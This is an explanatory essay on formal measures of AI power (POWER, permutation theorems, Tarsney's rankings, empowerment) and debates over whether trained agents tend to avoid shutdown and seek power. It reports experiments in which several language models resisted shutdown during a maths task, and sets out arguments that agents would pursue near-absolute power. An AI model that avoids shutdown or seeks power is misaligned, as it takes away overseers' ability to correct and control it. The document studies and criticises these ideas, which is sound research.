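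| Future | Idle | Drafting | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for ever | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Start drafting and continue | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Alternate | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Shut down | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Alternating between Idle and Drafting is never the only best choice, because the assistant does at least as well by staying in whichever state has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such futures "dominated".

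The simplest measure of power would be a state's optimal value averaged over reward functions, but this has two problems. First, it includes the reward of the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect. This is why Off had a higher optimal value than Idle when only Off had a reward, although the assistant can go from Idle to Off in one step. Second, the average usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards average 1/2, the average optimal value of Off is 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, although the agent can't do anything in Off in either case.

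POWER corrects both problems:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of V\*(s) − R(s) over reward functions R

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the current state. The remaining visits always add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In Off, the assistant gets the reward of Off at every step, so its POWER is 1/2. From Idle, it can go to any of the three states and stay there, so its POWER is the average of the highest of three rewards, which is 3/4. In Drafting, its POWER is about 0.738, slightly less than in Idle, because it has to go through Idle to reach Off.

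Turner and colleagues compare three states in an example of their own, using the same distribution of rewards:

- The first state is a dead end, with a POWER of 1/2.
- From the second state, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. Its POWER is the average of the higher of two rewards, 2/3.
- From the third state, the agent can also stay or move to a neighbour, but it has to come straight back from the neighbour. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

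The formula for the third state comes from grouping the steps in pairs. On the first step of each pair, the agent can get the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. On the second step it returns to the original state, where the reward averages 1/2, and this step counts γ times as much as the first.

The second and third states each offer two non-dominated futures, but their POWER differs, so POWER depends on more than the number of futures. In the third state, the two futures overlap because the agent spends about half its time in the original state even if it prefers the neighbour.

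### When POWER ranks menus by counting

POWER does rank menus by counting in one simple case. Suppose a state s leads in one step to any of n end states, and the agent remains for ever in whichever it chooses. If it chooses end state i, its later visits are all to i, and they add up to γ/(1 − γ). So

V\*(s) − R(s) = γ/(1 − γ) × the highest of the n rewards.

Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves only the highest reward. If the rewards of the n end states are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the highest averages n/(n + 1), by the same calculation as for the best of n options with independent utilities. The POWER of s is therefore 1/2 with one end state, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three, for any γ.

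If menus P and Q are sets of end states, their POWER therefore equals their expected indirect utility with independent utilities, 3/4 for P and 2/3 for Q. P also ranks above Q if we draw the rewards independently from any other distribution that is the same for every result and allows rewards to vary. As before, Q ranks higher if the three report formats always share one reward.

### More options under most distributions

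Turner and colleagues want to use POWER to study instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these intermediate goals, which are called instrumentally convergent.

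POWER alone can't establish this, because it depends on the distribution of reward functions. If we are sure that the agent gets a reward only in a dead end, the dead end has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that hold for most distributions, and they define "most" by permutations. We permute a distribution by shuffling its rewards among the states. State s has at least as much POWER as state t for most distributions if, for every distribution we could start from, at least as many of its different permutations give s strictly more POWER than t as give s strictly less.

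Suppose we can swap the labels of some pairs of states so that every undominated future available from t becomes a future available from s. Then, by the theorem, s has at least as much POWER as t for most distributions. If s also offers an undominated future that doesn't match any of t's, it is not true that t has at least as much POWER as s for most distributions.

The proof matches each permutation that gives t more POWER than s with one that gives s more POWER than t, by swapping the rewards of the same pairs of states. After the swap, s can do at least as well as t did before, and t can do no better than s did before, so s has more POWER. Repeating the swap would undo it, so no two permutations are matched with the same one. The permutations that favour t therefore can't outnumber those that favour s.

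The theorem applies to P and Q, because swapping the payment with the Word file turns everything in Q into something in P. Suppose three of the four results share one reward and the fourth has an independent reward, all between 0 and 1. There are four permutations, depending on which result is the independent one:

| Independent result | POWER of P | POWER of Q | More POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 1/2 | 2/3 | Q |
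| PDF | 2/3 | 2/3 | Tie |
| Word file | 2/3 | 1/2 | P |
| Plain text | 2/3 | 1/2 | P |

Two permutations favour P, one favours Q and one is a tie, as the theorem requires. In Turner and colleagues' definition, the permutations also involve the two states from which the agent chooses. If we fix the reward of those two states at 0, there are 60 permutations, and more of them still favour P (24) than Q (7), with 29 ties.

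But in the realistic case, the report formats all have the same reward and the payment's reward is independent, so Q has more POWER. In each of the other three cases, the payment has the same reward as two of the report formats, and the remaining format has its own. Few goals seem to be like that. If the realistic case has probability q and the other three are equally likely, P has more POWER overall only if q is less than 2/5.

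Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting permutations gives each one the same weight, although some may be more likely in practice. Equal weighting is an assumption much like anonymity, because if all permutations of the rewards are equally likely, the POWER of a menu of end states depends only on how many states it contains.

Tarsney, whose own rankings of power compare sets of lotteries, defends this kind of symmetry as an expression of ignorance. If we know nothing about an agent's final goals, we have no reason to think it more likely to assign a high utility to one outcome than to another, so we should treat every permutation of its utilities as equally likely. This is a good reason not to assume that the agent prefers reports to payments. But full symmetry also excludes something we can still know, which is that an agent is more likely to treat two formats alike than to treat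 a format and a payment alike.

### From POWER to choices

An agent's optimal action does not always lead to the state with the most POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Seeking POWER is therefore suboptimal for most reward functions in this example. This can happen because POWER averages how much reward the agent can get, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it is best.

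They therefore prove separate theorems about optimal actions, again by counting permutations. One concerns agents that maximise their long-run average reward. For most reward functions, such an agent tends not to end up in any particular state where it could stay for ever, if it can reach at least two other such states. Shutdown is usually a state of this kind. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who touches a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while one who survives can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them differ greatly from the game's real scoring.

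In the office assistant example, if the rewards are independent, shutting down and drafting are each optimal from Idle for only a third of reward functions. So the argument that most reward functions would make the assistant avoid shutdown also implies that most would make it avoid its job. Nobody would deploy an assistant with a randomly chosen reward function, so it matters how training selects goals.

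### Agents that don't choose optimally

POWER uses the best policy for each reward function, whether or not the agent could find it. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say you have the power to win the lottery. In the same sense, an agent that can type has power over any account protected only by a password, because one of the strings it could type is the password.

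They suggest replacing the optimal policy with the one the agent would produce for each reward function. Suppose one state leads easily to two end states. Another leads easily to one end state and can also lead to two more, but each of those is reached by only one of an astronomical number of actions. With independent rewards distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is 2/3 for the first state and 3/4 for the second. For an agent that can't find those two actions, the second state is worth only 1/2, so the agent has more power in the first.

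*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theorems about choices to agents that are not optimal. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and chooses a result. The procedure is retargetable from one group of results to another if some permutation turns every setting that favours the first group into one that favours the second. If n such permutations exist and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour the second group as the first.

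In their version of Pac-Man, the possible results are death, a cherry and an apple. Suppose the agent assigns them utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in some order. Of the six possible orders, two make death best and four make a fruit best. If all six are equally likely, an agent that picks the result with the highest utility is therefore twice as likely to survive as to die.

The theorem can also apply to agents that don't maximise anything. Turner and Tadepalli consider a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. This procedure is retargetable, and five of the six numbers lead to survival. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always chooses death, because that procedure is not retargetable.

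Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better training methods will be more retargetable. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are hard to find. DQN, an early deep learning method, explores too little to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere can't get it to leave. They expect a later method, Go-Explore, to be much more retargetable because it can explore the whole level. This is a plausible argument about capability, but an agent that could be trained to do many things might still reliably do what its developers trained it to do.

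What the theorem implies also depends on how finely we divide the results. For the office agent, any utility function that makes the payment best has three permutations that make a report best instead, so at least three times as many utility functions lead to a report as to a payment. But if we count payments to 1,000 suppliers as separate results, without changing the agent or its permissions, and no two results are equally good, then about 99.7% of permutations lead to a payment.

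### Do the theorems apply to trained agents?

The theorems are mathematically correct, but Turner and colleagues say the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner goes further in the dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

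The philosopher David Thorstad has been the most persistent critic of such conclusions. He raised five challenges to the leading theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and focused on three challenges to Turner and colleagues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

One challenge is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by permuting its values. Thorstad imagines having to choose between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. He could also blackmail or murder her, and these extra options increase the number of permutations that favour a crime without making him much more likely to commit one.

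Tarsney's appeal to ignorance is a partial reply, since an observer who knows nothing about Thorstad can't rule out the swapped values. But developers know a lot about how they trained an agent. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) offers a stronger reply that takes training into account.

They assume that an agent learns some goal that fits its training, meaning a reward function that would make its behaviour in training optimal. Many goals may fit. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the game CoinRun on levels with a coin at the far end. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit this training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

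Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and where it can't reach any state it visited in training. Their argument has three steps:

1. Permuting the rewards of states the agent never visited doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training.
2. Suppose shutting down is optimal for some goal. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it could collect the reward of some other state again and again. If γ is high enough, the shutdown reward must be larger than the reward of that other state, or shutting down would not be optimal.
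3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the larger reward repeatedly, so it does better by avoiding shutdown.

If there are n states that the agent can keep revisiting often enough, each shutdown goal can be turned into n different goals that avoid shutdown. Therefore, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training avoid shutdown. The formula is the same as for POWER, but here it gives a proportion of goals.

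Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with it. They call this a simplification, and Thorstad rejects it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He argues that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, its experience with garden snakes would make no difference. Thorstad thinks this conflicts with what we know about current models, which learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases, though imperfectly.

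The argument doesn't require all goals to be equally likely. Suppose a shutdown goal can be up to k times as likely as each of the n goals we get from it by swapping rewards. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown is then at least n/(n + k). With n = 99, this lower bound is 90% if k = 11, but only about 1% if k = 9,900.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how k compares with n. Thorstad's examples suggest that good training can make k very large. The CoinRun result shows that training can fail to separate two goals that agreed on every training level, although it involved a small agent in a simple game. The size of n is also uncertain, because it depends on how finely we divide the states. If we split every state in two without making the agent any less likely to shut down, n and k both double, and the bound stays the same.

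Thorstad also reviews experiments on language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, telling three models how to comply eliminated the resistance.

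These models are more than a year old, and the task involved no serious harm. The large effect of the instructions suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish their assigned task, rather than to stay on for the options that offered. That supports Thorstad's view that training shapes how models respond to new requests. But we can't infer from this how a model would behave if it had learned a goal that conflicted with its instructions.

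### Dreamland

Another of Thorstad's challenges concerns the number of states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. The agent does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the futures available elsewhere, so the theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

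Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two options. If agents would enter Dreamland, we have an easy way to make them safe. If they would instead see that its states are all much the same, counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour, and we can't infer that agents will avoid shutdown just because it is a single state.

The second option seems right, but it is less damaging than Thorstad suggests. Few likely goals distinguish between the states of Dreamland, so we can group them together, just as we can group the three report formats. Many more goals distinguish between states of the outside world, such as whether a supplier has been paid. An agent with one of those goals could have a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland. However, this reply depends on which goals are likely, so we can no longer claim that the argument works without any information about goals.

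### From avoiding shutdown to taking power

Thorstad's remaining challenge is that the theorems are about the wrong conclusion. He distinguishes three claims that people often combine under the name of instrumental convergence:

- Some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

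Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent might likewise find power useful and still not sacrifice everything else it values to get it.

The theorems about optimal actions partly support the second claim. A reward function can represent everything an agent cares about, including the welfare of others, so an optimal action already takes those concerns into account. This argument applies only to agents that we can describe as maximising a reward function. It also leaves open whether training is likely to produce a reward function that includes such concerns.

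The third claim needs a separate argument. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

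Tarsney replies that instrumental convergence is only one premise of the argument for catastrophic risk. The argument also requires that developers can't reliably train the tendency away before deployment, and that a highly capable agent with this tendency would be dangerous. Tarsney defends only the claim that the tendency exists, and is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument. This answers the objection that the theorems fail to establish catastrophe, because they don't have to do so alone. But it also means that a rise in POWER doesn't by itself indicate danger. For example, the office assistant gains POWER every time it stops drafting and returns to Idle, without reducing anyone else's POWER.

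## Why no goal-neutral ranking can compare every pair

POWER gives every state a number, but only after we choose a distribution of reward functions. Tarsney asks what we can say about an agent's power without choosing one. We can rank some pairs of menus whatever the distribution, but no ranking of every pair predicts an agent's choices correctly for all distributions.

### A random agent

Turner and colleagues' agents collect discounted rewards as they move from state to state. In Tarsney's more general setting, an agent has a utility function over the final outcomes of a finite decision tree, and there are at least three possible outcomes. A strategy can randomise between actions, so a menu that contains two lotteries also contains every mixture of them. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which is a substantive assumption about how it pursues its goals but leaves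 open what those goals are.

To represent an observer's ignorance of the goals, Tarsney lets chance pick the utility function, with all utilities between 0 and 1. The distribution must meet three conditions:

- Symmetric: as before, all permutations of the utilities are equally likely. If the outcomes are a PDF, a Word file and a payment, utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 are as likely as 0, 0.6 and 1.
- Regular: no kind of goal is ruled out. With three outcomes, each utility function is a point in a cube, and every region of the cube with any volume must have some probability.
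- Almost surely non-uniform: the probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero, because an agent with such utilities would have no goals.

The conditions don't require the utilities to be independent or specify whether most outcomes tend to be good or bad for the agent, because ignorance doesn't justify assumptions about either.

Suppose this random agent has to choose between two branches of a tree, and picks at random if it is indifferent. Tarsney calls a ranking weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose one branch as the other when that branch ranks at least as high. The ranking is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked branch, and absolutely convergent if it chooses that branch with probability 1. Each property has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

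### Four rankings of power

Inclusion, the simplest of Tarsney's four rankings, is strictly convergent. Suppose menu A contains everything in menu B and at least one more lottery. Because B contains all mixtures of its lotteries, some utility function makes the extra lottery better than anything in B. So do all utility functions close enough to that one, and by regularity, these functions have positive probability together. In every other case the agent is indifferent between the menus and picks one at random, so it is more likely to choose A. But inclusion isn't absolutely convergent, because the agent's favourite lottery may be in both menus. If A offers a PDF or a Word file, B offers only a PDF, and the agent is never indifferent between the two formats, it chooses A with probability 3/4.

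Inclusion also explains why information is useful for so many goals. Suppose an agent has two addresses for a client and doesn't know which is right, so its report has a 1/2 chance of arriving whichever it uses. If it can look up the right address without using any time or resources, it can make sure that the report arrives, make sure that it doesn't, or ignore the answer and keep the 1/2 chance. The lookup adds options to the agent's menu without removing any.

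Interiority is more demanding. Menu B lies in the interior of menu A if, starting from any lottery in B, an agent with menu A could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might expand a menu in this way, although this involves "quite a bit of idealization". Interiority is absolutely convergent because an agent with menu A can start from its favourite lottery in B and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, which gives a lottery in A that it prefers. This works for every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

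Such an agent will also take some risk to get the larger menu. Suppose B contains only a lottery with equal chances of three outcomes, while an agent with menu A can raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5 and leave 1/5 on each of the others. An agent with utilities of 1, 1/2 and 0 has an expected utility of 0.5 from B and 0.7 from A. It would try for A if the chance of failing and getting its worst outcome were less than 2/7.

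These results are elementary, but Gallow's objection that calling power useful is trivial does not apply to them, because neither ranking refers to the agent's own ends. The main weakness of these rankings is that they rank few real menus. Tarsney therefore adds permuted versions of them, which let us relabel the outcomes of one menu before comparing it with the other, much as in Turner and colleagues' permutation theorem.

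Permuted inclusion is weakly convergent, because symmetry makes the agent equally likely to prefer a menu or its relabelled copy, and adding lotteries to a menu never makes it less attractive. It isn't strictly convergent. In Tarsney's counterexample, Up leads to a fixed lottery and Down to a choice between two:

| Lottery | PDF | Word file | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
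| Down 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the PDF and the Word file turns Up into Down 1. Down also offers Down 2, so it ranks strictly higher than Up. But the payment has the same probability in all three lotteries, so the agent goes up if it prefers PDFs and down if it prefers Word files. These preferences are equally likely by symmetry, and Down 2 only helps agents that would have gone down anyway.

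Permuted interiority avoids this problem and is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Suppose one branch gives a fixed lottery with a 10% chance of a PDF, 10% of a Word file and 80% of a payment. The second branch gives 80%, 10% and 10% for the same outcomes, and lets the agent adjust each figure by up to one percentage point. The second branch ranks higher because swapping the PDF and the payment in the fixed lottery puts it in the interior of the second branch's set. An agent that wants only payments still chooses the fixed lottery.

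But some agents are nearly indifferent between the two branches. One with a utility of 1 for the payment, 0.99 for the PDF and 0 for the Word file would slightly prefer the fixed lottery without the adjustments, by 0.899 to 0.892. With them, it can move one percentage point from the Word file to the payment and get 0.902 from the adjustable branch, so it switches. Such agents make the adjustable branch the more likely choice. Tarsney's proof shows that they exist for any two menus that permuted interiority ranks, and regularity gives them a nonzero probability.

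| Ranking | Weakly convergent | Strictly convergent | Absolutely convergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interiority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permuted inclusion | Yes | No | No |
| Permuted interiority | Yes | Yes | No |

### A pair that no complete ranking gets right

All four rankings are partial. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can be even weakly convergent, using a choice between two branches. With three outcomes, they are:

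- Exclude: the agent rules out one outcome, and each of the others has a probability of 1/2.
- Boost: the agent raises one outcome to a probability of 3/5, and each of the others has a probability of 1/5.

An easy-to-please agent assigns a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to the others. It gets 1 from Exclude by ruling out the bad outcome, but only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 from Boost. A hard-to-please agent assigns a utility of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others. It gets 1/2 from Exclude and 3/5 from Boost. So easy-to-please agents choose Exclude and hard-to-please agents choose Boost.

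A distribution of only easy-to-please agents can be symmetric, if each outcome is equally likely to be the disliked one, but it isn't regular. We can make it regular by keeping 99% of agents easy to please and drawing the utilities of the other 1% independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The random agent then chooses Exclude more than 99% of the time. If 99% are hard to please instead, it chooses Boost more than 99% of the time. Both mixed distributions meet all three conditions.

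A complete ranking must compare this pair. Ranking Exclude above Boost is wrong for the second distribution, and ranking Boost above Exclude is wrong for the first. A tie is wrong for both, because it implies that the agent is equally likely to choose either branch. The same argument works for any larger number of outcomes.

For example, we could measure an agent's power by finding the highest probability the agent can give to each set of outcomes, then averaging over all the sets. Tarsney finds that this measure roughly matches the intuitive notion of power. But it scores Exclude higher (about 0.69) than Boost (0.65), so it fails to predict what hard-to-please agents do.

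Most agents are neither easy nor hard to please in this extreme sense. An agent prefers Exclude if its middle outcome is more than a third of the way from its worst outcome to its best. If utilities are independent and uniform, the probability of this is 2/3. The three conditions alone allow any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

We could try to avoid the problem by being more neutral still, and requiring every utility function to be as likely as its reverse, in which good outcomes become bad and bad ones good. Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents are then equally common. This settles the choice in favour of Exclude, because agents whose middle outcome is close to halfway also choose it. But it doesn't settle every choice. Suppose one branch lets the agent choose between Exclude and Boost, and another, Assign, lets it give the three outcomes probabilities of 58%, 40% and 2% in any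 order:

| Agent's utilities | Exclude or Boost | Assign |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1, 1/2, 0 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.58 |

The prediction now depends on how common middling utilities are, which the extra condition leaves open.

### Why counting can compare every pair

The counting rule is complete and doesn't refer to anyone's goals. On menus of sure outcomes, it avoids Tarsney's result and is the same as permuted inclusion, since we can relabel any menu's outcomes so that they all appear in any menu at least as large. The random agent is also more likely to choose the larger menu. If it is never indifferent between two of the four office outcomes, it chooses P over Q with probability 5/8.

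Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, prove a related result about collective decisions in which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. A person's menu is the set of outcomes she could get by reporting different preferences. If she is equally likely to have any strict ordering of the outcomes, a larger menu gives her a better chance of a highly ranked outcome. Under the same assumption, someone choosing from P gets her favourite of all four results with probability 3/4 and always gets one of her top two. With Q, the probabilities are 1/2 and 5/6.

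Counting works here because only the order of the agent's preferences matters, and symmetry makes all strict orders equally likely. With lotteries, how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another also matters, and symmetry doesn't determine that.

In Pattanaik and Xu's theorem, completeness came from anonymity, which makes all single-option menus tie. If we treat each lottery as an option, anonymity already conflicts with predicting what an agent will choose. Suppose one branch leads to a PDF for certain and another to an even lottery over a PDF, a Word file and a payment. The agent has no further choice in either branch, so anonymity ranks them equally. An easy-to-please agent likes two of the three outcomes, so the lottery gives it a 2/3 chance of an outcome it likes. It prefers the certain PDF if it likes PDFs, so it chooses that branch with probability 2/3. A hard-to-please agent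 likes only one of the outcomes, so it chooses the certain PDF with probability 1/3.

The tie may still be defensible as a judgement about power, but a ranking that includes it can't predict choices for every distribution.

Some defences of counting don't depend on predicting what agents will choose. In *Value neutrality and the ranking of opportunity sets*, Garnett (2016) argues that liberals who want to stay neutral between people's values should keep a pure counting component when they rank sets of liberties. Tarsney's result doesn't undermine this argument, because it concerns what agents will choose and not what a society should value. For the same reason, neutrality between values gives us no reason to expect an AI agent to choose the larger menu.

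### Silence or a distribution of goals

Tarsney concludes that any notion of power that ignores how agents get their goals will either leave some pairs of opportunity sets unranked or fail to predict choices. Anyone who uses power to predict behaviour therefore has to either leave many pairs unranked or specify and defend a distribution of goals.

Leaving a pair unranked is safer than ranking it, but the unranked pairs can be the ones that matter most. A developer may want to know whether an agent is more likely to seek a veto over several outcomes or a strong influence over one. None of the four rankings compares Exclude with Boost, so the developer can't use them to answer this question.

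We don't always need to specify a distribution in detail. To predict the choice between Exclude and Boost, we only need to know whether, in more than half of cases, the agent values its middle outcome at more than a third of the way from its worst outcome to its best. We could also consider a range of distributions and make a prediction only if all of them lead to the same one, following Foster's suggestion about uncertain probabilities.

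It is difficult to say whether a given agent is easy or hard to please. An agent that monitors a server may be content with anything except a crash, while one that has to find a particular document may care about only one result. The answer also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose an agent wants to send a report in any format, and there are five possible outcomes: sending it in each of three formats, making a payment, and doing nothing. The agent likes three of the five. If we treat the formats as one outcome, it likes only one of three, although its goal hasn't changed.

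A realistic distribution also has to reflect how the agent was trained, which was Thorstad's objection to permuting values. Experiments could help show how training shapes an agent's values. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad replies that examples like this often rely on very simple systems, and that language models understand much more about morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model recognises a bad plan, but we can't infer from a refusal in conversation how an agent would rank outcomes while carrying out a task. Neither example provides anything close to a distribution of goals.

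### Near-absolute power

A distribution is less necessary if an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent with absolute power has every possible lottery on its menu, so no agent can prefer a different menu, whatever its goals.

Absolute power is an idealisation, and perhaps impossible if we divide outcomes finely enough. But Tarsney points out that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose an agent could give any one of three outcomes a probability of 95% and each of the others 2.5%. With independent and uniform utilities, it would choose this ability over Exclude about 95% of the time, but it would choose Boost over Exclude only a third of the time.

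Agents may also take large risks to get near-absolute power. If the alternative is an even lottery over the three outcomes, a hard-to-please agent would accept an almost 65% chance of failing and ending up with an outcome it doesn't want. An easy-to-please agent would accept about a 32% chance of ending up with the outcome it dislikes.

But whether near-absolute power attracts an agent still depends on the alternative. An easy-to-please agent gets 0.975 from near-absolute power and 1 from Exclude, so it chooses Exclude. It would do the same even if near-absolute power let it give any outcome a probability of 99.9%. Tarsney acknowledges that near-absolute power may not tempt agents whose prospects are already very good, or who would lose a lot by seeking it.

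Agents might also object to seeking power, whatever the outcome. Tarsney accepts that no goal would be absolutely convergent in that case, since the aversion could be arbitrarily strong. The weaker forms of convergence might still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. This argument is less convincing for agents whose developers have trained them to avoid seizing power.

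If future AI agents have superhuman capabilities and a good chance of near-absolute power, Tarsney thinks the gaps in the four rankings may not make much difference in practice, because most agents would want that power. But if many agents and people hold each other in check, much as people do now, none of them can hope for that much power. Seeking more power would then be risky and could rule out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life, so we would again need to know the agent's goals to predict what it will do.

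## Empowerment and the evaluation of language-model agents

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later, giving every state a number without using any goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment* as an objective that any animal or robot could pursue. One of their examples is the board game Othello, where strategy improved after players discovered "mobility", the number of moves a player can make. Other things being equal, players with more moves do better.

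Klyubin and colleagues point out that counting actions is not enough to measure influence, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results at different times. They therefore use information theory, which engineers developed to study how much information a noisy line can carry.

### Influence in bits

Suppose an agent takes an action A, and its environment is later in a state S. The mutual information between them is the average number of bits that the state reveals about the action:

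I(A; S) = the average of log₂ [p(S | A) / p(S)]

Here p(S | A) is the probability of the state given the action, and p(S) is the state's overall probability. If the agent's actions don't affect the state, the two probabilities are equal and the mutual information is 0.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any choice of these frequencies could give, which is called the capacity of the channel from actions to states. N-step empowerment is calculated the same way, using sequences of n actions and the state n steps later.

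If each action always leads to the same state, p(S | A) is always 1, so the mutual information is the average of log₂ [1 / p(S)]. This average is highest when all k reachable states are equally likely, each with probability 1/k, so empowerment is log₂ k. Menu P (a report as PDF, Word file or plain text) therefore has an empowerment of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and menu Q (a report as PDF, or a payment) has an empowerment of log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

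In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks menus as the counting rule does. It also has the same problem, that the ranking depends on how finely we distinguish states. If we treat the three formats as one state, P gives 0 bits and Q still gives 1, so Q ranks higher.

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this problem with the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand. The result is the same if we look only at which page is open, but not if we include what the reader feels and sees while turning it. They treat two results as different only if the agent's own sensors distinguish them. The choice of sensors therefore determines what empowerment measures. As *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains, an agent whose only sensors detect its location has empowerment only over where it will be.

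Defining empowerment over what the agent can observe is reasonable for a robot that has to learn from its own experience, but bad for an administrator. An agent that can send payments but never sees the account would have no empowerment over the balance. An administrator should instead use states that record what the administrator cares about, whether or not the agent can observe them.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed a related measure of human freedom in the 1990s. He used entropy, the average of log₂ [1 / p] over the options a person might choose, where p is the probability of choosing each one. A person who is equally likely to choose any of k options has an entropy of log₂ k, which equals the empowerment of an agent that can bring about any of k results with certainty. But Suppes's measure falls if the person strongly favours one option. If someone chooses one option 98% of the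 time and another 2% of the time, the entropy is only 0.14 bits. A menu of two options still has an empowerment of 1 bit, because empowerment does not depend on how often an agent would choose each option.

Tarsney's result applies to empowerment because empowerment compares every pair of menus and ignores goals. In his example, Exclude lets an agent rule out any one of three outcomes, and Boost lets it raise the probability of any one of them. Exclude has an empowerment of 0.58 bits and Boost has 0.21, so empowerment wrongly predicts that hard-to-please agents will choose Exclude.

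### Unreliable actions

Empowerment differs from counting when actions are unreliable. Suppose an agent with menu Q gets the wrong result 10% of the time, so it sometimes sends a payment when it tries to file a PDF, and the reverse. By symmetry, its empowerment is highest if it tries for each result half the time. Each result then has an overall probability of 1/2, and there are two cases:

1. With probability 0.9, the agent gets the result it tried for. The state then contributes log₂ (0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits.
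2. With probability 0.1, it gets the other result. The state is then misleading, and contributes log₂ (0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits.

The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, so a 10% error rate removes almost half of the agent's empowerment. If failed attempts produced an error message instead of the wrong result, the agent would still have 0.9 bits, because an observer could tell which attempts had failed.

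An agent with more options can also have less empowerment than one with fewer if it is less reliable. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that can bring about either of two results with certainty to one that can aim for any of three but gets the one it wants only 23 times in 30, with the errors split evenly between the other two. The first agent has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has about 0.57.

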